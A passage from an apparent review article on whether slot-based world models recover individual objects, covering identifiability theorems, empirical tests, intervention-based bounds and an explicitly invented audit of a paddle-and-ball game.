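| Test | What it can refute | Why it cannot confirm that slots match objects |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-slot derivatives of the decoder | The claim that each pixel depends on one slot | The decoder may ignore leaked information, and other scenes may differ |
| Probes for a second object | The claim that a slot contains one object, if the objects are independent | A stronger probe might find a leak |
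| Agreement across random seeds | The claim that every run recovered the objects, if the runs disagree | All the runs may share the same error |
| Comparison with known simulator states | Any claim about the tested states | Untested states may differ |

Masked decoders always fail the first test, so a failure says little about how badly the slots are mixed.

Disagreement between seeds can be a sign that the training data allow several solutions. *InfluenceField* (Yang, Wang and Huang, 2026) trains a model that divides an image into grid locations and predicts how a change in one location spreads to the others. The learned pattern of influence correlated at 0.91 between seeds when training included simulated interventions, and at 0.43 when it did not. Agreement alone would not prove the pattern correct, so the researchers also compared it with the measured effects of interventions on the model.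 The direction of influence matched in 82% of cases.

The most direct test is to move the paddle in a simulator, keep the ball still and see whether the ball's slot changes. This follows the definition of slot identifiability and needs no probe, but an encoder with random starting slots must use the same start for both images. A single clear change refutes the claim that identifiability holds exactly. If 3,000 randomly drawn scenes show no failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate in scenes from the same source is below about 0.1%. This bound comes from the test and doesn't depend on any theorem.

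### Slots inside an agent

An agent has to follow objects over time, but the image theorems apply to each frame separately. In the examples from *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026), models that find slots separately in each frame outline the objects well throughout a video, but which slot holds which object changes at random between frames.

Agents handle the order of slots in different ways. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) describes COMET, an agent that simulates possible moves in the space of slots. For encoders trained on still images, COMET starts each frame's slots from those of the previous frame, which encourages a stable order but doesn't guarantee it. STICA, the agent in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, rearranges predicted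 and observed slots to match before comparing them, and its networks for choosing actions don't depend on the order.

Continuity can sometimes keep an order the same across observations. For the labels of hidden actions, *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) proves that a matching found separately for each observation is the same for all of them when the model changes continuously and the observations form a connected set. The same argument fails for slots if identical objects can trade places.

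Training for reward can also produce a state that omits the positions of individual objects. COMET builds on MuZero, a planning method that, in its standard form, trains a latent state to predict rewards, values and good moves, but not to reproduce the image. If a game's reward depends only on the horizontal distance between ball and paddle, a state that stores this distance might predict every reward correctly without giving either object's position.

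COMET avoids the most extreme version of this problem by freezing its slot encoder and training the model to predict the next slots. But the targets are the frozen encoder's outputs, which Vakhitov and colleagues call ground-truth slots. If the encoder mixes the ball and the paddle, the model can still predict the mixture perfectly. The policy also receives the slots only after they pass through a Transformer in which each slot can attend to all the others, so the third output may contain information about every object even if the third slot describes only one.

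Success at a task is also weak evidence about the slots, because an agent with worse slots can succeed about as often. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* tests agents that push a T-shaped block to a target. Across checkpoints of one encoder, the correlation between planning success and FG-ARI was 0.96. But an older encoder, whose slots split objects and mixed them with the background, succeeded 85.3% of the time when the world model also received the agent's own position and learned to fill in masked slots. The better encoder succeeded 84.7% of the time without either aid.

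A controllable object can occupy more than one slot. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) uses linear probes to find the slots that best predict an agent's actions. One slot held most of the useful information when the model had up to eight slots, but with more slots the information was in a pair, and combining the two improved performance.

### Learning objects from their dynamics

Actions and motion can also provide information that single images lack. If a joystick moves only the paddle, its effect distinguishes the paddle from the ball, whatever the decoder looks like. *World Action Verifier* (2026) relies on an earlier theorem by Lachapelle and colleagues that formalizes this idea. If each variable's next value depends on only a few current variables and actions, and some further conditions hold, the data determine the individual variables up to order and relabelling. *Disentanglement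 by means of action-induced representations* (2026) gives conditions on the set of actions instead, and its physics examples include a classical particle and small quantum systems.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, study models that predict the code of the next observation, without reconstructing any pixels. They assume that the latent state $z_t$ is Gaussian and changes according to

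$$z_{t+1}=Az_t+Ba_t+\text{noise},$$

where $a_t$ is the action. Under two further conditions, a model with minimal prediction loss recovers the state and the effect of every action up to one orthogonal map, that is, a rotation or reflection. Such a map can still mix two balls' heights, so the result does not separate objects.

One condition is that all parts of the state are similarly predictable. If 90% of the variance is predictable in the most predictable direction, more than $0.9^2=81\%$ must be predictable in the least predictable one. Otherwise the proof does not exclude codes that replace part of the state with a nonlinear function of something easier to predict. The other condition is that actions vary even when the state is the same. Data from an expert player who always makes the same move in the same situation violate this condition, because they contain no evidence of what another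 move would have done.

Unlike the slot theorems, this theorem has a version for imperfect training. When the encoder's excess loss is small enough, the error in the recovered state is at most a constant times that loss divided by the margin by which the predictability condition holds. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves a related bound for models without actions, and the bound held in the paper's experiments. But recovery was poor on consecutive frames from a reinforcement learning agent, whose movements were not Gaussian. The code predicted one latent variable with an $R^2$ of 0.71 and the other with an $R^2$ of −0.03.

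Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, remove the remaining rotation. Their example is a robot that has to slide a cup without moving a nearby knife. If a code number mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup can also shift the knife. Their method searches for the rotation in which the fewest pairs of a pixel and a code number affect each other. This recovers every variable up to order and sign if no effects cancel and no two variables have the same footprint, meaning the set of pixels that a variable affects in at least some scenes.

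Objects that move freely can easily violate this condition. Two balls that can reach every part of the screen have the same footprint, although they never share a pixel in any single scene. Even one ball is a problem, because its horizontal and vertical positions affect the same pixels.

Interventions with known targets are more powerful. Yang and colleagues note that a code learned from observed motion alone can still mix variables, by the same argument that applies to images. They assume that the learner sees the result of changing each block of variables and knows which block changed. If the model reproduces these results exactly by editing the corresponding learned block, and different edited states never lead to the same next state, then each learned block depends on exactly one true block.

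Their blocks are grid locations, not objects. The central step of the proof would work equally well for slots, but the learner would have to know which slot each intervention should change. They also bound the unwanted change in the other blocks by

$$\frac{\sqrt{2(\varepsilon_{\text f}+\varepsilon_{\text c})}}{\mu}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text f}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text c}$ are the mean squared prediction errors without and with the model's edit, and $\mu$ measures how well the predicted next states keep different states apart. If both errors are 0.0001 and $\mu$ is 0.5, the other blocks change by at most 0.04 on average (root mean square). If a ball comes to rest in the same corner from different positions, $\mu$ is zero and the bound is useless. A separate bound for recovering the pattern of influence in a linear model requires a lower loss than any of the paper's trained models reached.

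### Pretrained features instead of pixels

A slot model such as DINOSAUR reconstructs the features of a frozen vision network $\phi$, so its decoder has to reproduce $\phi(f(z))$, where $f$ is the image generator. The slot theorems then apply only if the combined function $\phi\circ f$ meets their assumptions, and it may not meet them even if $f$ does.

If $\phi$ were linear, an additive generator would remain additive, but a compositional one might not remain compositional, because a feature that averages pixels from the ball and the paddle depends on both. Vision Transformers are nonlinear and mix information across the whole image, so in general they preserve neither property. Their features may also omit details such as a ball's exact shade, and no slot computed from those features can then contain them. But features that omit shadows could make the combined function simpler than the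 original generator.

*Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) proves a theorem that starts from frozen features. Its assumptions include that the model matches the joint distribution of the features in three consecutive frames. Under these assumptions, the latent state can be recovered in blocks, and the block relevant to the task can be recovered up to an affine map. The theorem guarantees that this block is separated from the context, but not that objects are separated from one another.

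A slot model can also perform well because of its pretrained features rather than its slots. In the tests in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, the slot model still planned well when objects changed in appearance, but a model that used similar features without slots was almost as robust. All the models failed when an object's shape changed. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) makes a suitably modest claim, describing its slots as "object-centric components rather than guaranteed physical-instance segmentations".

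### Auditing a world model for a simple game

In an invented game, a white paddle slides along a strip at the bottom of a black screen, and a soft-edged red ball bounces above the strip and never enters it. The world model has three slots of 32 numbers each, a Slot Attention encoder and a masked decoder. It is trained on images from random play, and slot 3 appears to hold the ball.

The generator is about as favourable as possible. Every pixel belongs to at most one object in all scenes, both objects are irreducible, and they look different. But a single image depends on only three numbers, the ball's two coordinates and the paddle's position, while the model has 96. Its masked decoder is not exactly compositional, and its loss is above zero. The theorem for compositional generators therefore does not apply to this model, and the audit has to rely on tests. Suppose they give these results:

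| Test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Read the ball's position from slot 3 in 3,000 new scenes, with both objects placed at random | Always correct to within one pixel |
| Measure how the ball's pixels respond to each slot | 99% of the response is to slot 3, and only two directions within the slot matter |
| Read the paddle's position from slot 3 in the same scenes | $R^2$ of 0.35 |
| Replace slot 3 with its value from a scene with the same ball but a different paddle position, and predict the next frame | The predicted ball shifts by more than one pixel in 6% of cases |
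| Follow slot 3 through 3,000 games by a trained agent | It never switches to another object |

Random placement matters because a trained agent keeps its paddle under the ball, so the ball's position might predict the paddle's with an $R^2$ of 0.8 even if the slots were perfect. In randomly placed scenes the two positions are independent, so an $R^2$ of 0.35 on new scenes is evidence of a leak. The decoder test misses the leak because the other 30 directions in slot 3 have almost no effect on the picture. The replacement test shows that the leak matters, since the part of the model that predicts motion sometimes uses the wrong slot's information about the paddle.

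From this evidence, we can say at most that slot 3 gives the ball's position to within one pixel in at least 99.9% of scenes drawn as in the test, and that it switches objects in fewer than about one in 1,000 games played by this agent, each with 95% confidence. The slot also contains information about the paddle, which affects some predictions, so it would be false to say "slot 3 is the ball", and a plan that edits slot 3 to move only the ball could go wrong.

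### A design guide or a reason for trust

The theory was still useful in this audit for identifying the spare dimensions as a likely place for a leak, and it suggests retraining with smaller slots. Brady and colleagues likewise based their penalties on capacity and interaction on their 2024 theorem. A design rule can be valuable even if the conditions behind it hold only roughly, because experiments can show whether it works.

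Trusting a particular model requires more than a guarantee, and the critics have the stronger argument on this point. Buchholz and Schölkopf wrote in 2024 that algorithms for recovering the true latent structure of complex data were still lacking outside toy settings. Current agents are far from meeting the theorems' assumptions. STICA, for example, turns each slot into 16 choices among eight categories, so its code is not even continuous. The assumptions are also easiest to verify in a simulator, where the true states are available and one can test the slots directly. A guarantee would be most valuable for real scenes, but nobody knows their generator, which makes the assumptions harder to verify.

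Some critics might add that agents do not need separate slots, and *Next state prediction gives rise to entangled, yet compositional representations of objects* (2024) partly supports this. Models without slots learned overlapping representations of objects, and they represented similar actions on different objects more similarly than a model with separate slots did. This may help an agent reuse what it has learned, but it does not help someone who wants to read or edit one object's state.

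A theorem would give more reason to trust a trained model's slots if it bounded the mixing between them using quantities one can measure on that model. Yang and colleagues' inequality nearly does this for grid locations and known interventions. A robot that pushes one object at a time could supply similar interventions for slots, but the bound would still depend on whether each push changed only one object.
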